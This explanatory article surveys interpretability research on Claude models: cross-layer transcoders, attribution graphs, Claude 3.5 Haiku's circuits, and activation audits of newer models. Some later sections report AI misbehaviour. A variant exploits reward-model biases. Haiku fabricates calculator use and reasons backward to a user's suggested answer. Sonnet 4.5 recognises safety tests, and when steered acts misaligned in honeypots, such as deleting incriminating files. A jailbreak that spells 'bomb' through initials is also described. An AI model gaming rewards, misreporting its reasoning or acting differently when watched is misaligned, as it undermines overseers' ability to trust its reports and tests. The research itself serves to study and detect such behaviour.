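The left sum runs over layers and the right sum over all features. ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's output vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows as a strong feature becomes stronger. This should reduce the shrinkage that affected the Sonnet dictionaries.

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's estimate gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. The tests covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. Still, small errors at one layer feed into the next, and a copy that predicts a different token in half of the tests is a poor basis for explaining the original.

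### An exact copy for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate copy for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors by which it rescales its vectors before each layer processes them, and the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. They hold all three fixed in the copy and add the gaps back in as error terms. The copy then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

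The match is exact by construction. Even a transcoder with no active features would produce it, because the error terms would supply the entire output. The important measure is therefore how much of the output comes from features.

With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another linearly. The influence of a source feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ (W_dec,s^(→l))ᵀ J_l W_enc,t

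The sum runs over the layers from s up to the one before t. The matrix J_l describes how a change in the residual stream at layer l reaches t's layer and token, either directly or through the fixed attention heads. All the influences on t add up to its strength before the threshold. These influences are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, the prompt's tokens, error terms and possible outputs.

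### A small graph with numbers

Suppose a model completes "The currency of the country containing Paris is the" with "euro", and the graph has just two features. The numbers here are invented.

| From | To | Influence | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Paris" | France feature | 3 | 75% |
| Error | France feature | 1 | 25% |
| France feature | "say euro" feature | 2 | 50% |
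| Token "currency" | "say euro" feature | 2 | 50% |
| "say euro" feature | Output "euro" | 3 | 60% |
| France feature | Output "euro" | 1 | 20% |
| Error | Output "euro" | 1 | 20% |

Both features have a strength of 4, and the output's score is 5. France supplies 20% of that score directly. It also supplies half the input of "say euro", which supplies 60%, so its total influence is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The researchers do this for all paths at once. If A is the matrix of shares, with signs ignored, the total influences are

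B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In this example, 67.5% of the output traces back to the two tokens and 32.5% to errors. The tokens' share is called the replacement score. On one sample prompt in the 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and a set of per-layer transcoders scored 0.37, both with 10 million features.

Real graphs can have millions of edges, even for short prompts. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

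They then group similar features by hand into supernodes. Grouping is necessary because features are often narrower than the idea a reader has in mind. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The grouping is subjective, and the simplified diagrams in the Haiku paper depend on it.

### Testing a graph on the real model

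A graph describes the copy, so anything inferred from it about the original model is a hypothesis. The researchers test these hypotheses by changing a group of features in the original model and observing the later features and the output. In the invented example, switching off France lowers the score by 1 directly and by another 1.5 by halving "say euro", so the score should fall from 5 to 2.5. But if "say euro" has a threshold above 2, it turns off completely and the score falls to 1.

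In such a test, the researchers choose a layer, hold the MLP outputs up to that layer at precomputed values, and let the rest of the model run, usually with attention still fixed. This nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph, so the informative result is the knock-on effect, in this case whether a weaker "say euro" makes the real model less likely to output "euro".

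The tests are also not strict about the size of effects. The researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength to change the model's answer, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. A more systematic check on 20 prompts compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of switching off the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

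The copy matches the original less closely as the effects of a disturbance pass through more layers. When the researchers disturbed both in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. I am therefore inclined to trust a short link in a graph much more than a long chain.

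### What the papers disclose about Haiku's structure

Ameisen and colleagues describe their research model more openly than Haiku, though not completely.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 18 layers, with no MLP in the first | not given |
| Width | not given | not given |
| Training | pre-training only | pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
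| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Tokens used to train the transcoder | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Layers of the sample features | 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 | "first", "mid" and "final" |

The papers do not report Haiku's depth, width, parameter count or number of attention heads. They also do not establish whether Haiku is a dense model or a mixture of experts. A transcoder needs only the input and output of each MLP layer, so it could approximate either kind.

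Haiku's transcoder has about twice the error of the other one, despite having three times as many features and more of them active. This fits OpenAI's finding that larger models need more features to reach the same error, but we can't estimate from it how much larger Haiku is.

A cross-layer transcoder has as many layers as the MLPs it imitates, with the same number of features in each. The 18-layer model's transcoder therefore has about 590,000 features in each of 17 layers. Haiku's total of "30 million" features is rounded. An exact total would have narrowed down the model's depth, because it would have to be a multiple of the number of layers. For Google's open-weight Gemma 2 2B, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives both numbers, about 2.5 million features and 26 layers.

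The training cost would have disclosed more. Ameisen and colleagues estimate it only for Gemma 2 models. For the 2B model, two million features and a billion training tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each feature has one encoder vector and, on average, decoder vectors for about half the layers. With the usual six operations per weight and token, that gives:

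operations ≈ 6 × tokens × features × D × (1 + depth/2)

Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304, so the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰, close to the published estimate. For Haiku, the known factors multiply to about 2.9 × 10¹⁸, but Anthropic did not publish the total. Dividing the total by 2.9 × 10¹⁸ would have given D × (1 + depth/2), one equation in two unknowns.

The Haiku graphs also leave out layer numbers. In the methods paper, a node's height on the page shows its layer. In the Haiku paper, height shows the length of the longest chain of edges leading to the node from the prompt. The error terms for all layers at a given token are also combined into a single node. Every edge leads to a later layer, so a chain of ten features requires at least ten layers. The graphs can therefore set a minimum for Haiku's depth but no maximum.

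Haiku's tokenizer has two special tokens for capitalisation and one for a new line. The 18-layer model's tokenizer also has a "Caps Lock" token, so it encodes "DAG" as that token followed by "dag".

### How Haiku divides work by depth

Most of the graphs begin with features for particular words or other simple properties of the input and end with features that promote particular output tokens. More abstract features, for concepts and intermediate results, usually lie between them.

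Lindsey and colleagues measured part of this pattern without graphs. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active at each layer. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 100 features are active for the English version, 100 for the French and 50 for both, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

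Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more often. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than a smaller model's did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

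The graphs also suggest when Haiku moves information between tokens. After pruning, the last token often has nodes at every depth, while earlier tokens keep only nodes from early layers. Haiku seems to collect information from the earlier text in fairly early layers, then do much of the remaining computation at the last position. It stores some of this information at newlines and punctuation marks, which have little meaning of their own.

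Transcoders trained only on pre-training text had very few features for refusals. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about many separate kinds of harm in pre-training, and that fine-tuning then connected them to more general features for harmful requests.

### How much of this comes from the transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder can place a computation earlier than the model performs it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer of the 18-layer model gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. In a similar comparison, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

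This makes graphs easier to read, and it is reasonable when several layers only strengthen the same signal. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph left out. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if these features do reinforce each other in the model, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Because tanh never exceeds 1, an active feature adds at most λ to the penalty, however many layers it writes to, while four features in successive layers can add up to 4λ. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a small model of Boolean logic whose true steps are known. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations that gave the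 same answers.

This makes the exact depth of any feature in Haiku doubtful. The tendency of attention to work early may partly be an artefact. The sharp rise in language-specific features near the end may be too, if the transcoder has moved some late abstract features to earlier layers. The broad pattern is better supported, because a different kind of dictionary found features in Sonnet's middle layer that respond to one concept in many languages, and Lindsey and colleagues cite studies of other models that reached similar conclusions by other methods.

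### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic adds that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work. The published cases are therefore a selected sample. The language comparison avoids this selection problem because it didn't depend on finding a readable graph.

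Error terms are one cause of failure, because they influence other nodes but the graph doesn't show where they come from. When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they could not trace why Haiku refused. Graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where the explanation is that one feature kept another silent.

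The method holds attention patterns fixed, which causes a different kind of failure. When a passage about visiting Aunt Sally ends in a second "Aunt", Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph traces this completion to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why Haiku attended to that word and not another, which is the main thing to explain. In multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise leads back to the letter of the correct option without showing how Haiku recognised it as correct.

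### Tracing attention as well

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. Queries and keys both come from the residual stream, so if an autoencoder splits each token's vector into features, an attention head's match score for two tokens splits into pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms for errors and constants

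Here i indexes the features at the attending token, j indexes the features at the token it may attend to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. With 200 active features at each token, there are 40,000 products, which the researchers sort by size.

They also needed to know which heads carried each influence. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The team therefore replaced transcoders for this work with an autoencoder trained on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

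In the Aunt Sally example, some heads matched names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads, or fewer than half as many if they held the other heads' attention fixed. The paper does not give the number of heads. It presents the formula for plain attention and notes that rotary embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, would change it, but does not specify whether Haiku uses them.

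The study contains one finding about Haiku's weights that doesn't depend on a dictionary. Some heads attend when a stated property fits its object, as in "the color of a banana is yellow", and others attend when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of W_QK, which summarise whether a head favours matching or mismatched content, directly from the weights. The eigenvalues tend to be positive for the first kind of head and negative for the second.

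The formula explains a head's score for each token, but attention also depends on how that score compares with the others. The researchers still had to look for important negative contributions by hand. They found features that mark the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but error terms hid much of how Haiku computes them.

Several later methods do not use a replacement model. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) builds on this approach to trace a circuit in a single run of the model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space that queries and keys share into a few readable components. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling and description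 of groups of features, using one language model to propose descriptions and another to score them.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether tracing needs learned features. Ameisen and colleagues had found that individual neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features on their measures, though they expected neuron graphs to be useful too. Neurons are part of the model itself, so a graph made of them avoids the distortions of a transcoder. A neuron graph of a closed model would also reveal more about its architecture, because neurons labelled by layer and number would show the minimum depth of the model and the minimum size of its MLPs.

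## What the circuits show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has learned to do

Any customer can see from its answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku names state capitals, writes couplets and adds two-digit numbers, but not how it does these things internally. Lindsey and colleagues tried to work that out for about ten behaviours. The circuits would rarely help a competitor who wanted to build a model with the same abilities.

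### Recalling two facts in sequence

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" partly by identifying the state and then its capital, rather than only recalling a memorised sentence. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" also acts as a shortcut.

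The researchers then changed these features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led to answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from the same prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

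The study of Claude 3 Sonnet found that a California feature helped produce the answer to a similar question, but not what activated the feature. The swap in Haiku is much better evidence of a two-step route, because a memorised sentence about Dallas could not produce "Sacramento". The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Some replacements that weren't US states worked only at higher strengths, perhaps because they fit the circuit less well.

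### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended in "a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the team found that Haiku plans the rhyme before it reaches the end of the line, although they had set out to show that it writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

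Features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before Haiku has written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a "green" feature found in another poem, Haiku wrote a coherent line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. Steering at other tokens had no effect. The planned word also influences the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features help produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

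In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. This measures how well an inserted plan works, not how often Haiku plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may lack features for the other words, or Haiku may sometimes write a line without planning its last word.

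### Adding by two paths at once

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" using two main paths. In the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which tracks only last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. To label these features, the researchers recorded their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

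Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. The approximate path was mostly unaffected. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning would predict, so the circuit only partly explains the last digit.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku said it added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from human-written explanations and learned to add through a separate process. A closed model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about what happens inside it.

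The "6 + 9" last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, including in a table of astronomical observations where a period of about 39 minutes begins at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal's first volume appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature changed Haiku's prediction from 1995 to 1998. An outside observer could see that Haiku can complete such citations, but could not tell from its answers that it reuses part of its addition circuit to do so.

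### One circuit for several languages

Haiku's middle layers share many features between languages, as the overlap measurements described earlier showed. To find out whether it also uses them in the same way, Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and other features selected the language of the answer. The researchers then replaced each part separately:

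| Features replaced | Features put in their place | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| opposites | synonyms, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| smallness | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| language of the prompt | another language | the same meaning in the new language |

Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The circuit therefore varies more between languages than a simplified diagram suggests. English also seems to be the default, since the shared "large" features often have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. The step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, which these graphs can't trace.

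### Reaching a diagnosis

The medical prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, headache, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and Haiku has to choose one other symptom to ask about. It answers "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. Haiku names the condition in the explanation that follows, so a customer can see that it reached the diagnosis. The graph also shows that features for preeclampsia were active before the answer began and helped produce it. Their strongest inputs were pregnancy, then blood pressure.

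Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's output was a question about decreased appetite, a symptom of those disorders. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues from this example that Haiku's connections between features mirror those between the disease and its symptoms, but notes that the graph is only an approximation.

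Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case and warn against treating it as a reason to trust models' medical answers. In a less clear case, a man with signs of heart failure, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. That question is a good way to distinguish two heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared them.

### What fine-tuning attached to the assistant

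Given an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown person, Haiku fills in "Pickleball" if the prompt is not in chat format. In a chat, it apologises and replies that it can't find such a person. Based on the graph, declining appears to be the default, because features that are active in any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

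Switching on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku invent an answer, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies like "Hypothetical". But switching on the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, and most of the effects required setting features far above their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

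The circuit also helps explain an error that Haiku makes without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

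Refusing harmful requests depends on a similar connection between a topic and the assistant's role. One prompt asked Haiku to join the initials of some words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. The graph shows that Haiku produced the letters separately, with no feature for the whole word, so nothing triggered a refusal before it began to comply. It refused only when it started a new sentence. When the researchers activated a feature for making bombs on the word Haiku had just written, it could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to only 6%. Haiku had apparently not linked "bomb" to the request to make one.

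Lindsey and colleagues also studied a variant of Claude that had been trained to exploit biases in the reward models that score answers. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. The variant had learned to add a rhyme about the poem it had just written, and suppressing the bias features reduced the chance of this from about 48% to 12%. In both this case and the Batkin case, fine-tuning seems to have tied a disposition to the chat format.

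### When written reasoning matches the computation

Haiku can write out steps before giving an answer. In one problem, it needs the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it computing the root of 64, as its written steps imply. In another, it needs the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily compute. It writes that it used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph contains no sign of a calculation. The second finding is weaker because the transcoder misses part of what Haiku computes.

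In a third version, the user says they got 4 as the final answer. Haiku will multiply the cosine by 5 in its last step, so it divides 4 by 5 and presents 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer. Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion in the cosine problem, but it always found 8 in the square-root problem. A customer could run this last test and detect the bias, but the test wouldn't show that Haiku is dividing by 5.

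A reader commenting on Anthropic's post noted that this resembles the couplet, because in both cases Haiku chooses the end point first and then writes something that leads there. But the graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer.

### Counting characters to break lines

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines in more depth how Haiku predicts line breaks. A model must learn to do this because many of the documents it is trained on have lines of limited width. Haiku receives tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains, but by the third line of a text it predicts most line breaks correctly, for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

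Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop. The word, the full stop and the space before the word need ten characters, but only eight remain. Haiku has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines, subtract the count from the limit, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't yet written.

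The researchers found ten features for the current character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. They then averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, or feature manifold, on which Haiku represents the count. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in the averages.

A simplified example shows what curvature is good for. Suppose a model stored a count i and a line width k as lengths along one direction. An attention head can only multiply them, and 40 × 100 is larger than 40 × 50, even though a line of 40 characters is much closer to a limit of 50. Now suppose the model places each number on a circle, 2 degrees further round for each character. The head can rotate the count by 10 degrees before comparing, which gives

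match = cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

This is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width.

On this circle, however, neighbouring counts are only 3.5% of the radius apart, which makes them hard to distinguish. A second circle on which each character takes 10 degrees increases the distance to 17%. But counts 36 characters apart coincide on the second circle, so they look partly alike. Haiku's curve has the same kind of ripples, with the similarity between two counts falling below zero as they move apart, then rising again. Gurnee and colleagues show that such ripples are the best way to fit many distinguishable values into a few dimensions.

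Haiku has attention heads that perform this rotation. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets. One of them alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of their outputs distinguishes the two.

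In its late layers, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier built on this boundary scored a randomly chosen line break higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. A head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so its attention pattern indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head multiplies this number by a typical token length of about four characters and adjusts for longer or shorter tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

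Replacing the count within the six-dimensional space changed whether Haiku broke the line. Deleting that space harmed newline predictions much more than predictions of other tokens. The researchers also used the circuit to predict an error. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, so inserting it in ordinary prose should interfere with their counting. It did, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break. With most of 180 other two-character strings, the newline remained the top prediction. This is unusually good evidence for the circuit, because the researchers produced the error by changing only the text, without editing Haiku's activations.

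The study also found that dictionaries of three sizes divided the character counts in nearly the same way, although some features split by line width. This result is relevant to the concern that larger dictionaries may use more and more features to represent one curve.

Gurnee and colleagues reveal slightly more about the model's layout than the attribution graphs did. They number the first few layers but place later features only at "about 1/3" or "about 90%" of the model's depth. A layer number for either position would have given readers a good estimate of the total number of layers.

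### What the interventions prove

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the published cases are a selected sample and call them existence proofs. They suspect that the mechanisms are more widespread but don't guarantee it. The examples can therefore show that Haiku sometimes uses a mechanism, but not that it usually does.

Another worry is that researchers can read a plausible explanation into any large graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the features were labelled and grouped before the effects of changing them were measured. Because some of those effects match the graph by construction, the paper gives most weight to changes in Haiku's output. But in the language experiment, the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength. Such a strong intervention can show that features are able to change an answer without showing that they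 do so at normal strength.

The most convincing interventions produce a specific new answer. Suppressing a feature and watching a probability fall is weaker evidence, because random damage could also stop Haiku from saying "Austin" or "1995", but it is unlikely to make Haiku say "Sacramento" or "1998".

The labels are also a weak point. Another reader of Anthropic's post was concerned by an error of around 10% in a test that used feature descriptions to sort examples, but conceded that the descriptions might not need to be very predictive. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) notes that the rhyming result depended on a proprietary model and tools. Its tests on small open models also found planning, but only by steering with transcoder features; six standard steering methods failed. Transcoders may be the right tool, or the result may depend too much on them.

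Lindsey and colleagues defend the method partly because it can reveal unexpected mechanisms, which a researcher who tests only for expected ones can miss. The line-length study supports this argument. The researchers first tried to work without features and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent separately.

### Whether a rival could use this

Developers choose a model's architecture, data and training procedure, and training, not the developers, produces its circuits. The Haiku studies describe these circuits but leave out most of what a rival would need to reproduce them.

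Other models learn similar circuits independently. *ADAG* cites very similar circuitry for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, and *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports the same geometry for length and position in another model. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks developed a curve representing character counts just as its predictions became accurate. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone doesn't determine how well open models predict line breaks, so data and architecture evidently matter too.

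*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) directly tested whether knowing the geometry helps. It trained a model's internal character counts to follow an ideal helix, which improved line-breaking to an average error of 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the task did better, with an error of 4.6 characters. A rival could therefore use the published shape as a training target, but would do better to train on suitable text if it had any.

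A question about duplicate circuits in the comments on Anthropic's post is more relevant to model design. A transformer runs its layers in order, so it can't return to an addition circuit in an early layer if it needs to add again later, and would need another copy in a later layer. Knowing how many copies Haiku has, and in which layers, would help designers decide how many layers a model needs, but neither study of Haiku measured this.

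## Activation studies used to assess newer models around their release

The studies of Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku were research papers about models that customers were already using. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, and published the results in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The company believes this was the first such audit of a frontier model. It calls the audit "white-box", unlike black-box tests, which look only at behaviour.

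Auditors mainly want to know how training changed a model and whether its good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use, so the audits and their companion papers contain a lot about training and very little about layers.

### Recognition of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5

During training, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more and more often that a test scenario looked like a test. Models rarely do anything harmful after such a remark, so safety tests may make Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it would be in real use. Discarding the runs that contain the remark would not solve this if the model also represents scenarios as tests without mentioning it.

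The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on "the middle layer" of a snapshot of the model saved during post-training. They used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. On several tests of misalignment, the ten features whose activation increased most included some for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. For one set of scenarios, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase there can't come from the model's own remarks. Activations barely changed on documents like those in the pre-training data.

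Two features that became less active on the misalignment tests respond to mystical, often harmful AI characters and to jailbreaks about misaligned AIs. OpenAI saw roughly the reverse when it fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the dictionary, but the card identifies seven features by number, the highest being 1,016,802, so the dictionary must have more than a million features. If a feature's number is unrelated to its meaning, seven features from a dictionary of 2,097,152 would all have numbers that low only about 0.6% of the time. A size of 1,048,576, that of the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, would fit well. Knowing the dictionary's size would not reveal the model's width.

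The researchers steered the final model away from 14 directions that might represent recognition of being tested, to find out whether that recognition affects its behaviour. Ten of the directions were features. The researchers computed each of the other four by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt. For example, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing and the other described it as having a conversation. They ran the steered model on honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a model a chance to misbehave, and on two other tests.

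| Test | Remarks about a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective steering | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Steering with ten random features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the 8–9%. It is still hard to say what the steering removed. The researchers tuned its strength by hand, and they concede that a direction could combine recognition of tests with ethical concern. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without deliberating, which might only mean that steering had damaged its reasoning.

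Without steering, the features' activations were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot would be misaligned. Sonnet 4.5's good scores seem to come partly from recognizing tests, but even with the most effective steering, the final model behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4.

Another comparison used only the models' output scores for each possible next token:

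amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If a word scores 1 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 in Sonnet 4.5, its amplified score is 3 when α is 1. Text generated from the amplified scores contained more remarks about tests, and these often came earlier. An outsider could run this comparison on two closed models if their owner supplied scores for the whole vocabulary.

Anthropic also says that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training, which could explain why the model might recognise them. This disclosure about post-training is more specific than any in the 2024 papers.

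### Concepts injected into nine Claude models

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, which raises the question of how well models can report on their own activations. Lindsey (2026) tested this on nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey is also the first author of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study.

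The experiment used 50 random words. For each word, Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, and asked whether the model detected anything. The model succeeded only if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept, because after mentioning it, the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

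Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers no, so a general bias toward yes does not explain its successes. The model detected random vectors only when they were much stronger, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

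Customers can't inject vectors, so this ability has no direct counterpart in ordinary use. A different experiment comes closer because it uses prefilling, which lets users of some Claude models write the beginning of the model's answer. Lindsey prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector at the tokens before the prefill, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the prefill had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether an answer was its own.

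In Opus 4.1, injected thoughts were easiest to detect at a layer "about two thirds" of the way through the model. The prefill effect peaked "slightly over halfway", and the layer at two thirds had little influence on it, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. Lindsey tested layers at roughly even intervals through each model but gives their positions only in relative terms.

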